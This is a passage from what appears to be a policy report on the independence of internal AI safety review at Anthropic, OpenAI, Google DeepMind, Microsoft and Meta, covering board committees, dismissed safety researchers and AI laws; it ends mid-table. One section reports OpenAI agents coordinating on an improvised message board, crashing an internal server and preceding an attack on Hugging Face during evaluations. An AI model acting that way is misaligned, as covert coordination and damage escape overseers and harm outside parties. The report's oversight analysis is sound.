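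Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has mostly been a decision-maker rather than a reviewer. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was rewritten in February 2026, staff sent reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the RSO, who made the final decision together. The RSO also approved training and release decisions, oversaw the policy's implementation, interpreted it in doubtful cases and checked major contracts against it.

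Requiring a second executive's agreement constrains a chief executive, especially if the second executive is hard to dismiss. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). He took over from another co-founder. A founder can probably disagree with a chief executive more safely than Meridale's head of safety can. But the policy did not specify what would happen if the chief executive and the RSO disagreed, so it is unclear whether the RSO had a veto.

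The role also involves much self-review. A chief science officer has an interest in the success of the research, and Kaplan would have been judging the models it produced. Even an RSO with no other job would have received complaints that releases they had approved broke the policy. GAO would object to an auditor who voted on the decisions she audited, and the RSO's part in releases went beyond voting. Anthropic's high score from Stelling and colleagues is compatible with weak independence, because the company's detailed description of the role shows that the officer took part in the decisions.

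Other people at Anthropic had to check the two executives. Internal teams commented on the reports, and staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. The policy promised them protection from retaliation and a way to bring complaints about the RSO to the board. The RSO had to tell the board about breaches that posed material risks. The board also approved changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

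In 2025, Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team also reviewed the sabotage report that METR examined, and published its own assessment. The team's members were still employees, but unlike Meridale's head of safety, they had published their reasoning, so nobody could replace it with a two-page summary.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The 2025 frameworks of three other large developers give much less detail about who decides. Google DeepMind sent its plans for handling a dangerous capability to corporate bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the first, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the second. Both councils had members senior enough to get attention, but those members also had a stake in the company's research or performance. The words "such as" also left Google free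 to choose a different body for a difficult case.

At Microsoft, staff prepared the assessment and a recommendation, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. That could put some distance between the decision and the product teams, depending on who the delegates were. Microsoft also placed its framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight, and let employees raise concerns anonymously. As a large listed company, it already had an audit department that reports to directors, which gave it an advantage over younger companies. That does not show whether the auditors have ever examined the release of a model.

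Meta's process started closest to the product, with the relevant research or product teams reviewing the remaining risk. Reviewers from other fields joined them "as needed". A leadership team then approved the model, asked for more tests or required more safeguards. A team at Meta could therefore help review its own model, and the framework did not guarantee that anyone from outside the team would take part.

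### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Published frameworks contain little about how a company may dismiss the people who do this work. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

The three were more like Meridale's testers than its head of safety. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Mikita Balesni had tested whether models act against their developers' intentions. All three had also argued for preserving "monitorability", the ability of staff to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

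On 1 September, the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in the Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

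In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the three fired safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics.

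The three employees describe different reasons for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean leaking its secrets. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had been given the access for recruiting and says she had asked IT to remove it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

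On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In it, they deny being the source of the leak or knowingly working with outsiders beyond the terms of their jobs. They say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them. They ask OpenAI to preserve monitorability, to write clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations, and to keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

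Several facts are still in dispute. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the three say the rules were unfinished and nobody has told them what information they allegedly mishandled. They say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI removed them for their views on safety. The timing is consistent with that, but also with a leak investigation that began after a damaging article.

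OpenAI had good reason to protect its designs from competitors. Even Anthropic, which agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's, told its own employees not to share model architectures. Any sensible protection for reviewers would still limit what they can share. But a company can also use its confidentiality rules to get rid of a troublesome reviewer, because people who work with outside investigators handle sensitive material every day and will eventually break a rule or come close.

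### What would have protected them?

Protections in other industries would have helped these three to different degrees. The OCC's rule on removal covers a bank's chief risk executive, not staff at their level. The GDPR's rule would have required the three to prove OpenAI's motive, while Germany's would have required OpenAI to show what the three had done.

OpenAI could have followed a fair procedure without assuming that either side was right. It could have suspended the three employees' access on the first day to protect its secrets. It could then have given them written allegations and had someone outside the safety and research departments hear their answers before it decided. Instead, according to Korbak, the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard walked him out. If OpenAI's evidence is as strong as its leaders say, a hearing would have delayed its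 decision by a few weeks and made its account much easier to believe.

The employees who remain have to guess what the three did wrong. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, and there is no survey of OpenAI's staff like the one Boeing carried out, but his claim is plausible. An engineer who knows only that there was a "breach of trust" might stop answering METR's messages, whereas one who knew that the three had, say, sent design documents to a competitor could keep talking to METR without worrying. OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but it would not justify withholding written reasons from the people it dismissed.

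Outsiders have had similarly little evidence to judge from. In the commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. That is one writer's impression, and the informed observer in GAO's test would want to see the investigation file first. But the reported reaction shows why appearance matters, because the next time OpenAI's safety staff approve a model, some readers will wonder whether a colleague with doubts kept quiet.

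The bodies that received the letter may not be able to do much about this. The SAG's published duties concern models, not employment, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. The members of Congress whose letter Constantin describes asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. One of the researchers' fears has not come true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that METR is among the four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November.

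### The SAG and the RSO under the seven conditions

The table applies the seven conditions to the SAG under the 2025 Preparedness Framework and to the RSO under Anthropic's 2025 policy. "Undisclosed" means the answer is not in the company's framework.

| Condition | OpenAI's SAG | Anthropic's RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The chief executive or his designate appoints members for one year and can reappoint them. Rules for removal during a term are undisclosed. | Undisclosed. |
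| Pay | Undisclosed. | Undisclosed. |
| Reporting line | Advice goes to the chief executive or his designate. The members' own managers are undisclosed. | The RSO had to tell the board about serious breaches. The RSO's manager is undisclosed. |
| Access to information | The SAG receives the reports and other relevant material, and can ask for more tests. Direct access to models and logs is undisclosed. | The RSO received the reports and comments from internal teams. Direct access to models and logs is undisclosed. |
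| Budget and staff | Leadership provides the resources for the framework. A separate budget is undisclosed. | The RSO oversaw resources for the policy. A separate budget for review is undisclosed. |
| Power over the decision | The SAG recommends. Leadership can reject its advice or act without it. | The RSO decided jointly with the chief executive. The rule for disagreements is undisclosed. |
| Absence of self-review | Undisclosed, because the framework neither names the members nor bars them from reviewing their own work. | Fails, because the RSO approved decisions and also oversaw compliance with the policy. |

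OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is separate from the final decision, but the person who makes that decision chooses the group's members and can ignore their advice. OpenAI could strengthen the group by giving the board control of appointments and by delaying any release the group opposes until leadership has answered in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer already shares in the decision, so more power would not make the officer more independent. Anthropic would need someone else, with no part in approving the model, to check what the officer and the chief executive had decided.

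Both companies could fill in most of the undisclosed entries without revealing anything about their models. OpenAI could name the SAG's members, state whether their bonuses depend on launches, and publish how often leadership has rejected their advice. Zero rejections after dozens of reviews might mean that leadership always listens, or that the SAG has learnt not to recommend anything leadership would refuse. The SAG's written recommendations would help to distinguish between these explanations, and the SSC already has the power to request them.

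## Can a board committee supply the independence that staff reviewers lack?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of directors, whom the chief executive cannot dismiss, and it can halt a model release that he has approved. Such a committee might make up for the weaknesses of staff reviewers who depend on him. Whether it does depends on who its members are, what they find out, and whether they could use their power if the rest of the company opposed them.

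### How the chief executive left the committee

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Sam Altman, the chief executive, Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo. Some of the company's technical leaders, including its chief scientist, also joined. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had dismantled a safety team weeks earlier, and described the committee as a new team that he would lead.

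Altman was therefore helping to write advice about his own decisions and then helping the board decide whether to take it. At Meridale, this would be like the chief executive joining the head of safety's review of Tern and then voting on their joint report. Altman was still on the committee in August, when OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

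In September 2024, OpenAI took Altman and Taylor off the committee, made Kolter its chair and gave it the power to delay a release. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the US National Security Agency. The board recorded the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

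In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Because attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed those of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains OpenAI's promises to that state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions.

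Under both, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. The California agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Suppose Meridale's safety framework accepted any filter that caught at least half of the dangerous requests. Tern would pass, but a committee with this power could still hold it back. The product head would therefore gain less by loosening the framework.

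The SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board. He may attend all the company's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about AI safety or security. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The agreements also bar directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues. On these issues, directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This addresses a gap in company law, which doesn't treat the shareholders' common wish for profit as a bias.

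The rule is hard to enforce, though. A director who wants a launch can argue that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that the world is safer with OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. Both arguments are about the mission, so the rule allows them, and nobody can check whether they are the director's real reasons.

Neither document defines independence for SSC members. The California agreement defines it only for the company's board, which must have a majority of independent directors. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides whether a director meets this test. Stock exchanges take a similar approach but also list automatic disqualifications. Delaware's announcement has no definition, but Delaware's formal statement includes the same test, according to *Statement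 on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners that had opposed OpenAI's original plan.

Within the SSC, the California agreement restricts only who may be chair. The other members can sit on both boards, and the agreement would not stop Altman from rejoining the committee. The unpublished consent may bar him. But OpenAI has to warn California only about material changes to the committee's authority, not changes to its membership.

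### Two boards with nearly the same members

In September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) published its assessment of the agreements' first year, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit can remove company directors who neglect safety, but nine of its directors would be judging their own conduct. OpenAI addresses this with annual training, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on the two sets of duties.

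Directors with two seats are also more exposed to investors. According to the coalition's earlier statement, shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They can't remove Kolter this way because he has no seat on the company's board, so the rule about the chair protects him from that vote as well as separating his duties.

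On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, became the second person to hold this position at OpenAI. He joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, notes that his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and left nine of the eleven directors serving on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still belong to the SSC, three of its five members are directors on both boards.

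Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, so he brings expertise and perhaps some old loyalties. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He published this on the day he joined, so he is unlikely to clear models just to be agreeable. He also works at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will now stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the committee's gain in expertise is partly a loss for the government's testers.

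### Money and staff

Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. A reviewer whose other businesses grow with OpenAI has what accountants call a self-interest threat, though these ties don't show that D'Angelo has ever favoured a launch. The California agreement sets no limits on SSC members' pay, shares or outside business.

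Even Kolter and Christiano serve a charity that profits from OpenAI's success. In October 2025, the nonprofit held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, and the coalition warned in 2025 that this might bias the SSC towards speed. This incentive is weaker than a personal bonus because the money would go to good causes, but it may also be harder to notice, since a director who wants to fund cures for diseases can believe that approving a launch does good.

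The SSC has a better claim to resources than any staff reviewer. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people, models and research that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's full board decides. Meridale's head of safety has no such right when the research head refuses her computing time. However, most of the nonprofit's board members also direct the company that would have to supply the resources. *OpenAI Report Card* also overstates the agreement when it describes a duty to staff the SSC properly, because the agreement entitles the nonprofit to resources but does not specify the committee's share.

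*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. The nonprofit's announced hires worked on grants and general operations. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the company they oversee has thousands of employees.

### What the committee has done with its power

The best evidence that the SSC can act comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the coalition, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and he recalled no pushback. This is more than outsiders know about how often OpenAI's leadership follows its Safety Advisory Group, but they still don't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. They therefore can't tell whether a delay was due to a dangerous model or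 a late report.

The attack on Hugging Face tested the committee's access to information more than its veto. OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, the staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a security evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

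Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these events. The chair's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if the directors saw nothing either. A power to halt releases also does little during a test, because the test can continue without the committee's approval. The SSC's remit includes model development, so it might have been able to intervene. Whether its approval right extends that far depends on how the contract defines "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published the contract.

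The coalition concluded that the nonprofit might not be providing the oversight the agreements were meant to ensure, and might lack the staff and access to do so. It rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, but potentially noncompliant on resources and on the rule that only the mission counts. The first rating has better support than the other two, because the SSC could have help that was not announced, and a serious accident could happen without directors putting profit first. The coalition acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

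OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks before its Preparedness Framework specified any safeguards for models at that level. The SSC therefore had no published limit to hold the company to. It could still refuse the release, but it would have to defend its own judgement against the company's experts.

OpenAI presents the SSC as strong and improving. In its announcement about Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation said the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and that governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". OpenAI has promised that the SSC will oversee its investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

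Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a different impression at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Because the question was about staffing, his answer is weak evidence of how OpenAI views its commitments, though the coalition treats it as a sign of that. It does confirm that the SSC has no researchers at the nonprofit who could check the company's tests.

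### The dismissal that lasted five days

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors found that a legal power can have little practical force. The nonprofit's board had undisputed authority to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November four of its six members dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with them. Three of the four were outsiders who, according to OpenAI, held no equity in it. They would have done better than today's board on most tests of independence.

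Within days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

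The directors could use their power only if enough employees and investors accepted the result. They had also published almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to side with them against a popular chief executive who was about to make many employees rich.

The dispute over Altman's removal does not show that a board committee can't stop a release. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the directors had acted within their discretion, Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Delaying one model is also a much smaller step than removing a chief executive. Employees keep their jobs, investors keep the leader they backed, and the committee can lift the delay when the tests improve. This may be why Kolter met no resistance.

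A long halt would be a harder test. If the SSC blocked a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a competitor, or blocked one weeks before a public share offering, the employees and investors who defeated the board in 2023 would have similar reasons to oppose the committee. The SSC would have two advantages over that board. It could point to a specific failed test as its reason, if someone had shown it the results, and California could take the company to court for the breach if it released the model anyway.

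Not For Private Gain wants the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of the SSC's reasons for each important decision. The coalition's aim is to catch directors who think about profit, but the record would also help a committee that had made an unpopular decision for good reasons, because it would give the committee evidence to show employees that it had those reasons when it decided.

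Another weakness in 2023 was that the directors relied for information on Altman, the man they were supposed to oversee. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor replied by citing the law firm's finding about the reasons for the dismissal, but that finding does not settle whether the board was well informed.

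### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tries to keep the people who choose its directors independent. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and is designed so that they have no financial interest in the company. The sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The company therefore has a say in who oversees it, but its chief executive cannot replace a trustee he finds difficult on his own.

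The trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that these shares at first let the trust elect one of five directors, with the number due to rise to two and then three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, discloses that directors elected by the trust will hold a majority of the seats. The trust can generally remove these directors as well as elect them. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have to find directors willing to do so.

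The filing also shows that a company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic will count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from needing a majority of independent directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, concludes from the full filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

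An older commentary, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, made a similar criticism, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It quotes a description of this provision as a failsafe against the trustees. A failsafe is reasonable if five people might misuse control of a very valuable company, but the trustees will know about it whenever they consider a decision the founders and employees would hate, much as OpenAI's directors now know what happened in 2023.

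Anthropic's trustees have fewer financial ties than OpenAI's SSC and are much less involved in releases. They choose directors, who oversee the executives, who decide on releases based on staff reports. If Anthropic had built Tern and launched it carelessly on 1 March, the trustees could have replaced some directors in April, but a committee with the SSC's powers could have stopped the launch in February.

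Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. The filing requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' interests at all on a safety question.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has gone furthest in funding an outside body with its own staff, but its Oversight Board reviews content moderation decisions and does not approve AI models before release. Since 2020, the board has ruled on whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta must carry out those rulings unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's advice on general policy, but must respond publicly.

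Members of Meta's Oversight Board can decide cases fairly freely, because Meta cannot remove them for a ruling it dislikes. Their financial independence is weaker. Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back, which protects current rulings from a budget cut. But the trust will eventually need more money, so members who want the board to survive have a reason to avoid angering its only funder. An AI company that funded its reviewers this way would have to settle in advance who decides whether to renew the funding.

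The board has also struggled to get complete information from Facebook. In 2021, Facebook asked it to review the suspension of Donald Trump's account. Facebook did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review, until the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. Facebook then said that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions. The board learnt how large the programme was from newspaper articles based on documents that an employee had leaked. That October, it complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The board had a protected budget and its own staff, but it could not inspect Facebook's systems to check the company's answer.

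### Can a committee repair a dependent review?

Suppose Meridale's board sets up a committee of three outside directors who can halt a release. If the head of safety's advice to delay Tern, which the chief executive partly overruled, had gone straight to this committee in February, the directors could have held the launch until the filter was better. A committee can correct a bad decision well when, as here, the head of safety has already put the warning in writing.

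If she had softened her report to please the chief executive, or sincerely believed that the filter was good enough, the committee would have received a reassuring document and had no reason to use its power. The table shows how much this matters, using the invented example of a reviewer who was afraid of her boss. Of the 100 models she reviewed, 20 were flawed. She cleared ten of those and objected to two of the sound ones. The table assumes that the company follows her advice unless the committee decides otherwise, that the committee settles every dispute correctly, and that its own testers, if it has any, find nine in ten of the flaws she let through.

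| Arrangement | Flawed models released | Sound models held back |
|---|---|---|
| No committee | 10 | 2 |
| A committee that rules on her objections | 10 | 0 |
| A committee whose testers also recheck a random quarter of her clearances | About 8 | 0 |
| A committee whose testers recheck all her clearances | 1 | 0 |

The committee in the second row is independent and never makes a mistake, yet the company releases as many flawed models with it as it would without it. The committee's only effect is to prevent two needless delays. It would help more where the chief executive often overrules sound objections, but it still couldn't catch a flaw that the reviewer never raised, because it rules only on her objections.

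Random checks may be worth more than the third row shows if they also make the reviewer more careful, as the Gujarat results tentatively suggested. The committee could also improve on random selection by rechecking the models closest to a danger threshold or those whose launch date the company had already promised to customers.

A committee can also try to make the staff less dependent. It could appoint the head of safety, set that person's pay, and receive the testers' results before any manager edits them. Merely inviting staff to bring their worries to directors may not work, given the experiment in which internal auditors saw more threats in reporting to a board committee than to management. Regular private meetings with everyone who works on the tests would be safer for staff than a special meeting with one person who has a complaint.

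Such meetings can also bring out things that don't belong in a report. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before he resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He objected to the company's reliance on trial and error, and the article does not suggest that the reports were false. A director who read them all might still not have known what Robinson thought of the company.

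The committee would also need some say over dismissals. Actions "relating to safety and security" need the SSC's approval, but when OpenAI's three dismissed researchers wrote to the SSC in October, outsiders could not tell whether removing safety staff counted as one, because the contract that answers this is unpublished. If such dismissals don't count, the company can remove the people who supply the committee's information without asking the committee.

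None of this would help much with sincere but mistaken optimism, which the committee's own testers could also develop after a few years of working with the people who build the models. The committee could rotate them, or have outside assessors report to it directly. The committee would still have to decide how many failures are too many, and three part-time directors may decide badly. But they would know that the filter missed half of the dangerous requests. For OpenAI's SSC, a few full-time testers with direct access to the models would probably be more useful than a third member who sits only on the nonprofit's board.

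## What do AI laws and voluntary agreements require of internal review?

OpenAI's board committee gets part of its power from an agreement with two attorneys general who had a say in the company's restructuring. Most developers have made no such agreement, so their internal reviewers depend on general AI laws and their employers' public promises. The main US laws require a developer to describe its internal governance but let it decide whom the reviewers answer to. The European Union's code of practice is more specific about who should do which job.

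### Four roles in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Measure 8.1 of the code's safety chapter divides responsibility for these risks into four roles, which are roughly the three lines model with a board committee above it. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process. The executives whose work creates the risks, such as the heads of research and product, own and must manage them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work. A fourth person, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the process is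 adequate.

The code's clearest rule on independence is that the executive in the third role, who monitors the risks, must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may create those risks. Meridale's head of safety would probably qualify, because she runs neither research nor product, although the chief executive could still set her bonus and overrule her. Meridale would have more trouble with the other roles, since its board has no safety committee and its audit head has never examined a safety decision.

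OpenAI's Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, would not qualify for the monitoring role. This does not put OpenAI in breach, because it could give the role to someone else. The code also lets a company choose a different structure that suits it. Following the suggested division only creates a presumption that the company has met the measure.

Under the code, companies should also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Staff who assess risks should have "sufficient independence" to judge them without bias, but the code does not define how much is sufficient. The code lists as one sign of a healthy culture that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Boeing's 2016 survey shows how useful such surveys could be, provided someone outside management sees the answers.

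The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaching the AI Act, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, so breaching it is not in itself grounds for a fine. A reviewer whose chief executive ignored her objection could tell the AI Office, but the code gives her no right to have it answered.

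### State laws in the US

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out.

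Suppose Meridale earns enough for the law to apply. Its framework might state that the head of safety reviews each model and advises the chief executive, who may overrule her without giving reasons. This would count as a description of internal governance. Meridale would break the law if it launched Tern without the promised review, but not merely by promising a weak one. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

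SB 53 does more for staff who want to report a danger. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company must leave that person out when it shares the report. Meridale's two testers could therefore get a warning about the chief executive to the board without going through his office.

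The law also forbids retaliation. An employee first has to show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This protects a reviewer more strongly than the GDPR would.

However, the protection covers only reports about a breach of the law itself or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A report about a filter that lets through code for breaking into office routers might not qualify. The law protects reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't list outside safety organisations, so an engineer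 who confides in one can't count on this protection.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated eleven days after SB 53 took effect, covers more subjects than the law. It invites reports about anything that might break a law or company policy, or create a serious health or safety risk to customers, society or OpenAI. It allows anonymous reports and prohibits retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. But this protection is only a promise by OpenAI, which also decides whether a reviewer acted in good faith.

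New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and like that law it requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them decide how to structure internal review. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York is also creating an AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

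Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could compare what Meridale promised in its framework with what happened to Tern, and could ask the head of safety whether anyone had pressed her to change her advice. But a yearly audit would usually come after the launch. It will also add less if the developer can pick a lenient auditor, as the Gujarat factories did.

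The 2025 versions of two California bills tried to deal with that problem by regulating the auditors. SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and would have let him withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence from the industry. Developers could have volunteered for certification in return for some protection against lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to prefer whichever body certified most easily. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of their misconduct. Both bills covered outside reviewers and would have changed the position of Meridale's own staff very little.

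### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, they agreed to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The three parts could support one another, with internal controls producing the evidence, the auditor testing it, and the committee hearing from the auditor without relying on management. In practice, each signatory can arrange them to suit itself. OpenAI's first safety committee was also a board committee, and the company's chief executive sat on it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, which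 risks they investigate and what the public learns.

The accord has had some effect, though. In November, OpenAI presented its programme of outside assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Sam Altman's stronger promise, made on 12 September, that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access.

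### Four assessors inside OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside a developer but is employed by another organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations that would send assessors. The table combines OpenAI's description of the work with the assessors' own.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
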